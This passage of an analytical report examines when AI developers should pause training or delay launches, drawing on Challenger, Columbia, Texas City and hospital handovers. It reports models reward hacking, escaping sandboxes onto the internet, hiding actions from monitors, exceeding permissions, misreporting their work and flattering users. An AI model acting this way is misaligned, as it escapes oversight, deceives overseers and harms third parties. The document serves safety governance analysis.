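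The formula has a serious weakness in practice, because the company that estimates *L* may not be the one that suffers it. Stopping the tests in June would have delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money. The break-in harmed OpenAI too, but it harmed Hugging Face first. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A company that counts only its own losses will let too many doubtful runs continue, even if it applies the formula correctly.

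### The case for carrying on

Stopping a run at the first odd sign can prevent staff from understanding what the sign means. Developers run tests to bring out bad behaviour, and they may learn more by letting the model continue. OpenAI kept its smaller training runs going in August partly for this reason. But staff can often preserve the evidence even if they stop the run. When responders took Artifactory offline, they preserved its storage, and Anthropic later studied one of its own incidents by re-running the model from saved points in the transcript. The need for information is a good reason to continue inside a sealed environment, unless the alert suggests that the environment is no longer sealed.

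Delay does harm too, but holding one test for half an hour does a tiny fraction of the harm of postponing a training run, and the two should not be judged alike. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" when Anthropic held back new models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of his essay about a postponed training run, in which he called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

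Competition turns the argument about cost into a moral one. If a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless company may end up with the more powerful model. A proposal that Fudan University summarises makes this point about long pauses, concluding that a laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less and that leading laboratories in several countries should pause together under effective verification. This is a strong objection to one company stopping AI development for a year, but it has little bearing on whether an engineer should suspend a run overnight, because rivals gain little from one night.

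The strongest objection to OpenAI's rule is alarm fatigue. If 99 of every 100 pauses turn out to be needless, staff will resent them. They may start to explain alerts away so that they can get back to work, or press for a higher threshold so that fewer alerts reach them. Either would weaken the monitoring, even if the rule itself stayed strict. OpenAI's answer is to apply the rule only to its most severe alerts, which should limit the number of pauses. OpenAI has not published how often those alerts turn out to be false, so it is unclear whether this has worked.

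### The case for stopping by default

A training run that continues while people discuss an alert can make later harm more likely, and some harm cannot be undone. OpenAI found that models had sometimes received rewards after exploiting their environment. Axios describes one such model, which copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and was scored as successful. Each further day of such training can strengthen the behavior.

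Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so in principle they can go back to one from before a problem began, provided they know when that was. OpenAI's team noticed the message board around 26 May, but investigators later found that models had first written a file to Artifactory on 20 April, about five weeks earlier. By late July OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of models, far more than a stop in May would have affected.

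The other main argument for stopping by default is that the people who decide often have reasons to want the run to continue. They have usually worked on it, may have promised its results to someone, and know exactly what they would lose this week by stopping. The danger is uncertain and may fall on strangers, so even an honest person can read an ambiguous log as reassuring. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an organisation's incentives to favour whoever gives the less cautious assessment. Stopping by default helps because anyone who wants to continue must then produce evidence that others can examine.

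Fear can distort judgement as well, and a rule that lets anyone stop the work also gives power to an employee who is mistaken or malicious. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the risk of sabotage seriously and considers a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a pause and a compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. She still prefers an immediate right to stop, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours. To limit abuse, she would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. That seems a sensible balance, because a saboteur could waste no more than an hour of computing without that approval.

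### Challenger and the burden of proof

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a clear example of what happens when engineers must prove danger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA planned to launch the next morning, after a night well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch until then.

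NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that it had been up to them "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He said this reversed the usual flight review, where the engineers had to show that the shuttle was ready.

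They could not meet that standard with the evidence they presented. O-rings had been damaged on the coldest launch, but also on one at 75°F (24°C), so temperature looked like a poor explanation. When the commission later included the launches without damage, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The information existed in January 1986, but nobody had put it together in time for the call. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in early July, when the important observations were spread between teams.

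Under the formula, demanding proof means refusing to stop until *p* is close to 100%, however large the loss. NASA's managers could have postponed the launch until a warmer day, and with seven lives at risk, even a modest probability that the engineers were right would have justified the delay. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the opposite flaw, since staff must pause unless *p* is close to zero, however much harm the pause does. That is reasonable for a breach of a critical boundary, where the possible loss is very large and a pause does little harm, but it would be a bad rule to apply to every alert a monitor raises.

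Challenger also shows that a careful organisation can get used to repeated alarms. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights that landed safely, and over several years NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the damage as acceptable. Something similar may explain why OpenAI staff let a test continue when they could see models passing messages, although the company has not published their reasoning.

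The comparison with Challenger has limits. Investigators studied Challenger because it ended in disaster, and they don't hold similar inquiries into launches that went ahead over an engineer's objection and landed safely. NASA also had to decide on only one launch, with the relevant experts on the call. An AI developer may have to make the same kind of decision many times a week, at short notice, about behaviour nobody can yet explain.

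### What the companies paused in 2026, and how they restarted

OpenAI began its first large pause of the summer without proof of danger. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then its next major model, had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Once a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI applied this requirement as a precaution while it was still assessing the model.

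On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI started its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Much of the other work had to wait for upgraded environments, and Help Net Security reports that safety and alignment research came first.

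In the same period, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skill and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August.

OpenAI's September pause was broader and came closer to the rule of stopping first. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, the company suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

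This was a much better basis for restarting than the repairs of early July, because OpenAI tested whether the models could get out again. According to The Tribune, the company found no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. That result does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors could see. OpenAI also chose the test, ran it and judged the result itself. It did not describe the restart publicly until 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

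The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

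OpenAI restarted under a lasting restriction as well. It now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages instead. This partial stop probably hinders its work little, since OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most tests. It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe what those safeguards would be.

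In late November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect the model from theft.

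Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait, described in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait two weeks before using the model for research to make later models more capable. A fixed wait avoids some of the problem of motivated judgement, because the work stops without anyone having to raise an alarm or win an argument. However, two weeks may be too short to find a problem like OpenAI's, where 55 days passed between the first sighting and the stop.

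### What the companies have promised

Published commitments to pause deal mainly with what a model can do. METR found in December 2025 that eight of the 12 safety frameworks it examined set conditions for halting development, and nine set conditions for halting release. Developers generally promise to stop if a model becomes dangerously capable before adequate safeguards are ready. Meta, for example, promises to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Such a promise would not have helped OpenAI's staff decide what to do on 27 June, when they knew how capable the model was expected to be but not what it was doing.

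Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR counted. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

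Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the pledge. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU, but he also wrote that the company would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely. The delay is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were pulling ahead, a situation that the old pledge was supposed to cover and the new policy exempts.

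In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. If OpenAI applies them, a team could not patch a server and resume, as happened on 7 July, without explaining why the models were safe to run.

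OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that if nobody can yet make a sound safety case for a very advanced model, a developer that insists on one should expect to pause. OpenAI restarted training three days after publishing its guidelines, while it was still working on the framework that would put them into effect.

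## What a launch date does to safety testing and judgement

A company can pause a training run without its customers noticing. Postponing a launch is harder, because by then the company has usually told customers, partners and its own staff when to expect the product. The date can affect how long staff test the model and how willing managers are to act on the results, even if nobody has raised a concern.

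### How a date squeezes testing

The final tests require a finished model, so they come late in the schedule, and earlier delays leave less time for them if the launch date is fixed. Suppose a developer plans ten weeks of training and four of testing before launch. If training overruns by three weeks, only one week remains for testing. A 30% overrun in training has then cut testing time by 75%, without anyone having to decide that safety mattered less.

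A delay also costs more as the launch date approaches, so the formula for pausing a run requires a higher probability of harm late in the schedule. In an invented example, a delay would avoid a possible loss of $100 million. Two months before launch, a delay would cost $1 million, so it is justified if the probability of that loss is above 1%. In the last week, with contracts and advertising at stake, a delay would cost $20 million, and the probability has to exceed 20%. A warning that would have delayed the launch two months before the date may therefore not delay it in the last week.

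Some of the extra cost of delaying a launch is real, and a company is right to count it. Money it has already spent and can't recover is not a reason to launch, though it may feel like one to whoever approved the spending. Nor is the embarrassment of an executive who promised the date, though it may feel like one to the executive.

Making an exception to meet one launch date also makes the next exception easier. If a team skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the next team can cite that launch as evidence that the test was unnecessary. Diane Vaughan found the same process behind the Challenger launch and called it the "normalization of deviance". People depart from their own standard, see no harm, and come to regard the departure as normal.

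### Columbia's foam and NASA's deadline

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a good test of Vaughan's idea, because investigators documented both a long drift in standards and a deadline. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing.

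NASA's design rules prohibited the shuttle's external tank from shedding debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris still hit the shuttle on every flight, and over 113 missions NASA came to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. In 1988, after debris from a booster rocket struck the shuttle Atlantis, mission control immediately had the crew inspect the damage. In 2003, managers did not ask Columbia's crew to look for damage, and they declined to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit despite three requests from staff.

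NASA had gradually relaxed its standard for dealing with foam loss. In 1992, for the first time, it launched a shuttle before closing its inquiry into foam lost on the previous flight. In October 2002, foam came off the same part of the tank that would later shed the piece that hit Columbia. NASA had classed every earlier loss it knew of from that spot as an "in-flight anomaly", but it put this one in a less serious category and set the deadline for finding the cause later than the next launch. It then moved the deadline past Columbia's launch too.

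The schedule pressure came from the International Space Station, which was over budget and late. NASA planned to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004 to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The date was realistic when managers approved it. But NASA kept the date as delays used up the slack, and eventually it needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

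Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In monthly briefings to the head of NASA, more than half the slides typically covered how many days of slack remained. Staff recovered days by working through holidays, doing tasks in parallel and reducing some tests. By December 2002, managers estimated that Node 2 would be one to two months late, but the official target didn't change.

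The deadline cannot have started the drift, because foam had been coming off that part of the tank since at least 1983 and the date came out of planning in 2001. The Board concluded only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the last two foam strikes. The October 2002 downgrade fits that view, since the schedule then had almost no slack, but it could also have been one more step in the existing drift.

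An email from Linda Ham suggests that normalization is only part of the explanation. Ham chaired the team managing Columbia's flight and had attended the review that cleared the previous shuttle to fly with the foam problem unsolved. Five days into Columbia's flight, she wrote that the reasoning used at that review "was lousy then and still is". She is unlikely to have written that if she had come to regard foam loss as normal. But the Board found that most of her questions were about what the strike meant for the next launch, which she was also responsible for preparing. Vaughan's idea explains why foam loss looked ordinary to the organisation, and the schedule helps to explain why Ham, who saw that the argument was weak, asked mostly about the next launch rather than the flight in progress.

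Managers may not notice the pressure they create. Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the Board, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The Board judged that the evidence favoured the workers, which is a reason to give little weight to an executive's assurance that a launch date had no effect.

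By 2006 NASA was working towards finishing the station by 2010, and it again delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before completing its safety tests, according to Space.com's *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. Managers insisted they were still willing to delay.

### OpenAI's launches in 2024 and 2025

The best-known early case at an AI developer is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then only months old. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the new tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was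 safe.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests took a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had held rehearsals and lined up human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with senior managers that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

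The two sides agree about the week but dispute whether it was long enough. In OpenAI's favour, it also did testing beyond that week. More than 70 outside experts helped to assess GPT-4o, and OpenAI used the weaknesses they found in earlier versions to design later tests. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass. But passing does not show that the process was sound. A team that finds nothing in a compressed week also sets a precedent for compressing later tests, as NASA set a precedent for accepting foam damage each time a shuttle came home with it.

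OpenAI's testing periods appeared to be getting shorter by April 2025. In a Financial Times report that month, reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), eight people familiar with the testing told Cristina Criddle that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release the following week. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

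That recollection allows an estimate of what a shorter period might miss. If testers have a 50% chance of finding a particular fault within eight weeks, and the chance of finding it is the same each week, they would find it about 89% of the time in six months, 29% of the time in four weeks and 8% of the time in one week. These assumptions are invented, but a one-week test is clearly a poor way to look for a fault that takes months to appear.

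OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work faster. If automation let testers do ten weeks' work in one, the chance in the example would rise from 8% to 58%, so OpenAI could be right about faults that the automated tests look for. Its reply is less convincing about faults that nobody has thought to test for, which people tend to find by using a model for a long time.

The Financial Times also reported two ways OpenAI saved effort on safety testing that would not show in the number of days spent. OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects, to find out what someone determined to misuse them could get from them, but it had done so only to a limited extent and with an older, less capable model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI also ran some safety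 tests on near-final versions and then kept improving the model before release. The company called those versions "basically identical" to the released ones. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice because the public then uses a model that differs from the one tested.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call", and began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

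OpenAI's account of the sycophancy case mentions no deadline or rival, so the case is weak evidence about launch dates. It is much better evidence about which kinds of doubt can stop a launch. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The testers therefore had only an impression that something was wrong, while the measured results were favourable. Challenger's engineers had a similar difficulty when managers asked them to prove that a cold launch was dangerous. OpenAI later promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

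In December 2025, about two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, several news organisations reported that Sam Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He wanted them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and he postponed other projects, including advertising. The memo shows how quickly a rival's release could change priorities across the company, but it is not evidence that anyone shortened a safety test. Postponing other products may even have freed some staff.

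### Three launches delayed in 2026

The launches of 2024 and 2025 are an out-of-date guide to how OpenAI behaves under pressure, because it twice held back a flagship model in 2026. The first was GPT-6 Astra, whose development OpenAI had slowed in August because of its hacking ability. On 1 September a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because everything stopped after the accidental Hugging Face break-in and then because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

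OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking tools. It first gave them to a small group that included the US government, and planned to widen access once it had seen how the group used them. The company warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Interrupting paying customers by mistake has a commercial cost, so these restrictions are more convincing evidence of caution than a promise to be careful.

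Delaying a launch does not guarantee a well-behaved model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The delay may have improved the controls around Astra more than its behaviour.

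OpenAI went further in its second decision, dropping plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want a new model to show.

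OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, even though it was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. In April 2025 the company had launched a model whose behaviour troubled its testers. Its decision to shelve one on behavioural grounds seventeen months later is consistent with the promise it made after the sycophancy episode. The public evidence comes mainly from a senior employee describing her employer's decision, but the company had little obvious reason to invent a fault in its own product.

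Meta's delay is harder to assess. On 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had delayed the launch of Muse by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes Muse as the company's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg was answering calls for the industry to slow down, and he offered the delay as proof that a company can act without asking its rivals to do the same. He therefore had a reason to present the delay favourably, and he did not describe any particular fault that the extra months had fixed.

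### What made the delays possible

OpenAI's rule on "critical" models covered GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who wanted to launch it without stronger safeguards would have had to argue for breaking a published policy. The company had also just had a very public accident. After July, nobody at OpenAI could plausibly say that a model was unlikely to escape its limits, and a second break-in soon after the first would have been far more damaging.

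OpenAI also had another model to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because the original GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. By late October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster and cheaper model (Willison, 2026). A company that can launch an older or smaller model gives up less by holding back the newest one, so it can act on weaker evidence of danger. The 2024 fallback plan worked on the same principle.

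The mood in the industry probably helped too. Altman and Dario Amodei had both called for slower development earlier in September, so it would have looked hypocritical two weeks later to launch a model that had failed its own company's tests.

According to Infobae, Altman backed a slowdown shortly before OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public. An offering gives managers a reason to show investors new products on time, but it also makes a scandal just before the sale very expensive. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while planning an offering, so the pressure to impress investors does not always lead to a launch. But that decision came ten weeks after a break-in that made headlines, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do after two years without such an incident.

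Zuckerberg argues that the market already rewards caution. He wrote that users will abandon agents that don't do as they are told, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This argument is reasonable for faults that customers can see, but weaker for harm to people who aren't customers, because they can't punish a developer by cancelling a subscription. They can sue only if they find out what happened and can show who caused it.

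Rivals' releases seem to be the more persistent pressure. People familiar with OpenAI's testing blamed competition for the short test periods of 2025, and a rival's model prompted the code red. Competition also affects the standard a model has to meet. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its permission. Customers can easily compare how often two agents finish a job, but they may never notice which one exceeded its authority. If a rival sells a more persistent agent, the company with the stricter standard loses business before it gets any credit for its caution, if it ever does.

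### Ways to resist a date

The simplest defence is to decide which test results would block a launch before anyone knows the results. In 2024 OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored above "medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score down. A rule like this lets people have the argument when less is at stake. The Astra delay is some evidence that it works, although the accident in July makes it impossible to say how much the rule achieved alone.

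Criteria fixed in advance cover only the dangers people thought of when writing them, which is how the sycophantic update passed. Managers can also change them. Richard Feynman, the physicist who served on the Challenger commission, observed that when engineering can't keep up with a launch schedule, people alter the safety criteria, often with arguments that sound logical, so that flights can still leave on time. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when competition is strongest. The company must meet certain conditions to do so, including making a public acknowledgement.

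A company can also give the final approval to someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date. This avoids the conflict Ham faced at NASA, where she had to judge the damage to one shuttle while preparing the next for launch. A serious finding about the first would have delayed the second. But separating the roles achieves little if the launch date also limits the reviewer's time. Before the GPT-4o launch, staff warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the test results. A reviewer in that position can check that the tests took place, but has little chance to question them or ask for more.

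A minimum testing period addresses that problem because a training overrun then delays the launch instead of shortening the tests. The case for it rests mostly on the tester who remembered dangers emerging after two months, and on the general point that rare faults take time to find. No global standard set such a period when the Financial Times reported in 2025. Anthropic's 14-day wait is similar in form, but it applies to internal research, not launches.

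The main objection to a minimum testing period is that it measures time instead of quality. A team could spend two months repeating easy tests, while a well-prepared team with good automated tools might learn more in two weeks. A minimum would work better if the period began only when testers received the version the company meant to release, and restarted after any substantial change. This would also discourage companies from testing one version and launching another. The rule would be expensive for a company that updates its models every few weeks, so it makes most sense for models with new or dangerous abilities.

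Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and widening access as evidence comes in. It addresses a serious argument against long private testing, that launching a product exposes faults no laboratory would find. Within two days of fully releasing the sycophantic update, OpenAI's staff discovered what its checks had missed, and the company concluded that real use helps it spot subtle problems. If that is right, a developer that keeps a model private for six months may spend much of that time without finding the faults that matter.

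Releasing to a small group first can provide some of the same information while exposing fewer people, but only if someone is looking for the right problem and has the authority to stop the wider release. OpenAI gave the sycophantic version to a small number of users before the wider release, and they liked it. The company was measuring whether people preferred the new answers, and people often prefer flattery. After the episode, it planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

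The argument for learning from launch also depends on whether the company can undo the harm. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, and most users had found the withdrawn version merely irritating, although the company acknowledged risks to people in distress. If a model helped someone steal records from a hospital's network, withdrawing it would not undo the theft. To prevent that kind of harm, a developer has to find the fault before launch or keep the dangerous ability from most users, as OpenAI did with Astra.

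## How long people on watch can be kept on duty

Staff know in advance when a launch will keep them busy. A serious alert can arrive at any hour, and working out what it means may take longer than a working day. If an alert is still unexplained at midnight and the engineers who understand it best have been working since nine that morning, their manager can keep them on or hand the problem to rested colleagues.

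OpenAI's responders were still working almost 13 hours after an alert on 19 July 2026. According to OpenAI's log, the alert was recorded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping tests at 17:37 and were still deleting an administrator account at 00:55 the next morning. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, but OpenAI does not name staffing as a factor in its report, and the dates alone are not evidence that it was one.

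Keeping the same people on watch preserves knowledge they haven't written down, such as which explanations they have ruled out and which odd details they meant to go back to. Replacements have to rebuild that knowledge, possibly while the model is still running. But tired people miss signals and cling to their first explanation, which is a reason to relieve them.

### What tiredness does to attention and judgement

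Attention can decline within the first hour of a shift. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer move round a blank clock face and respond whenever it made a double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. Men who rested every other half-hour avoided the decline. Flagged transcripts are more varied than a moving pointer, so reviewers may stay attentive for longer, but they too are watching for a rare signal among many harmless ones. Mackworth's result is a good reason to keep turns at routine review short, even when the shift is long.

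An engineer who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by midnight. In *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997), Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid tested 40 people, once while keeping them awake and once while giving them alcohol. After 17 hours awake, the participants did about as badly at a hand-eye tracking task as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries.

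Interpreting a log takes different skills from tracking a target, and *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), by Yvonne Harrison and James Horne, tested skills closer to those a responder needs. Ten people played a marketing game in which conditions kept changing, once when rested and once during 36 hours without sleep. Lack of sleep did little harm to their answers on a written reasoning test, but in the game it made them persist with approaches that had stopped working and slowed them in taking in new information. The group was small and 36 hours is much longer than one hard day, so the study is a better guide to the kind of mistake a tired responder makes than to when the mistakes begin.

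The effects of short nights add up. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, describes a laboratory study that controlled the sleep of 48 adults. After two weeks of six hours a night, people's attention lapsed about as often as after a whole night without sleep, yet they felt only slightly sleepy. Managers will therefore learn little by asking responders whether they are fit to carry on.

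### Exhaustion and a bad handover at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. The escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a crew that was probably exhausted and had received a poor handover.

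The day operator at the control panel had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He slept five to six hours a night but felt most rested after seven hours. The Board estimated that he had lost 1.5 hours of sleep a night, or 43.5 hours in total. Three of his colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 consecutive days.

For three hours, liquid flowed into the tower but not out. The pressure rose sharply several times, and each time the crew relieved it without effectively questioning why it kept rising. The Board considered this fixation typical of fatigue.

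The night shift had begun filling the tower and wrote "ISOM: Packed raff with raff" in the log. From this entry, the day operator could tell that the unit contained liquid but not which steps remained. The night and day operators did not speak face to face at the shift change, and BP had no policy requiring them to.

The Board concluded that fatigue had probably contributed, but it could not isolate the effect. A rested operator might have made the same mistake, because a faulty gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158. The operator was also running three units alone, a job that BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when nothing unusual was happening.

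A supervisor who had left the site that morning telephoned shortly after 1 p.m. and suggested another way to relieve the pressure. Neither he nor the crew raised the possibility that the tower was too full. Consulting someone away from the control room did not help because they discussed only the pressure, a symptom the crew was already trying to treat. A fresh engineer at an AI developer could make the same mistake if the outgoing team told her only its favoured explanation.

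### Whether a better handover prevents mistakes

Hospitals have studied handovers more closely than most employers have, partly because handovers became more common. Limits on doctors' hours almost certainly increased the number each patient goes through, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a US government summary of patient-safety research. Night handovers are especially risky. The incoming doctor has more patients, knows few of them and has less senior supervision, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*.

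In the best-known attempt to make handovers safer, junior doctors at nine hospitals adopted a standard method called I-PASS. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) counted errors before and after the change, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from treatment fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

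The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain some of the fall in errors. But the rate of harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. The error rate fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so a company that copied only the form should expect a smaller improvement.

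In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers. They found lasting improvement in eight of nine items 18 months later, but no significant change in readmissions or complications. Those outcomes have many causes besides handovers, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a complete form as proof of safety.

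### Limits on hours and on-call work

After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that no federal regulation or industry guideline covered fatigue at US refineries. According to its *Status Change Summary*, the board asked the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, to write a standard. AI developers in the United States have similar freedom today, since federal law sets no general limit on adults' working hours.

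Nuclear plants have much stricter rules. eCFR's *Work hours*, in the federal fitness-for-duty rules (10 CFR Part 26), applies to staff in specified safety and security jobs. They may work at most 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. They must have ten hours off between shifts, or eight in some schedule changes, and an unbroken 34 hours off in every nine days. Plants must also give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average work week to 54 hours or less.

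Under these rules, the engineer who started at nine could stay until one in the morning. She would then have to stay off until 11 a.m. and could work only ten hours that day. The Texas City schedule of seven 12-hour shifts, or 84 hours a week, would have broken the limit every week.

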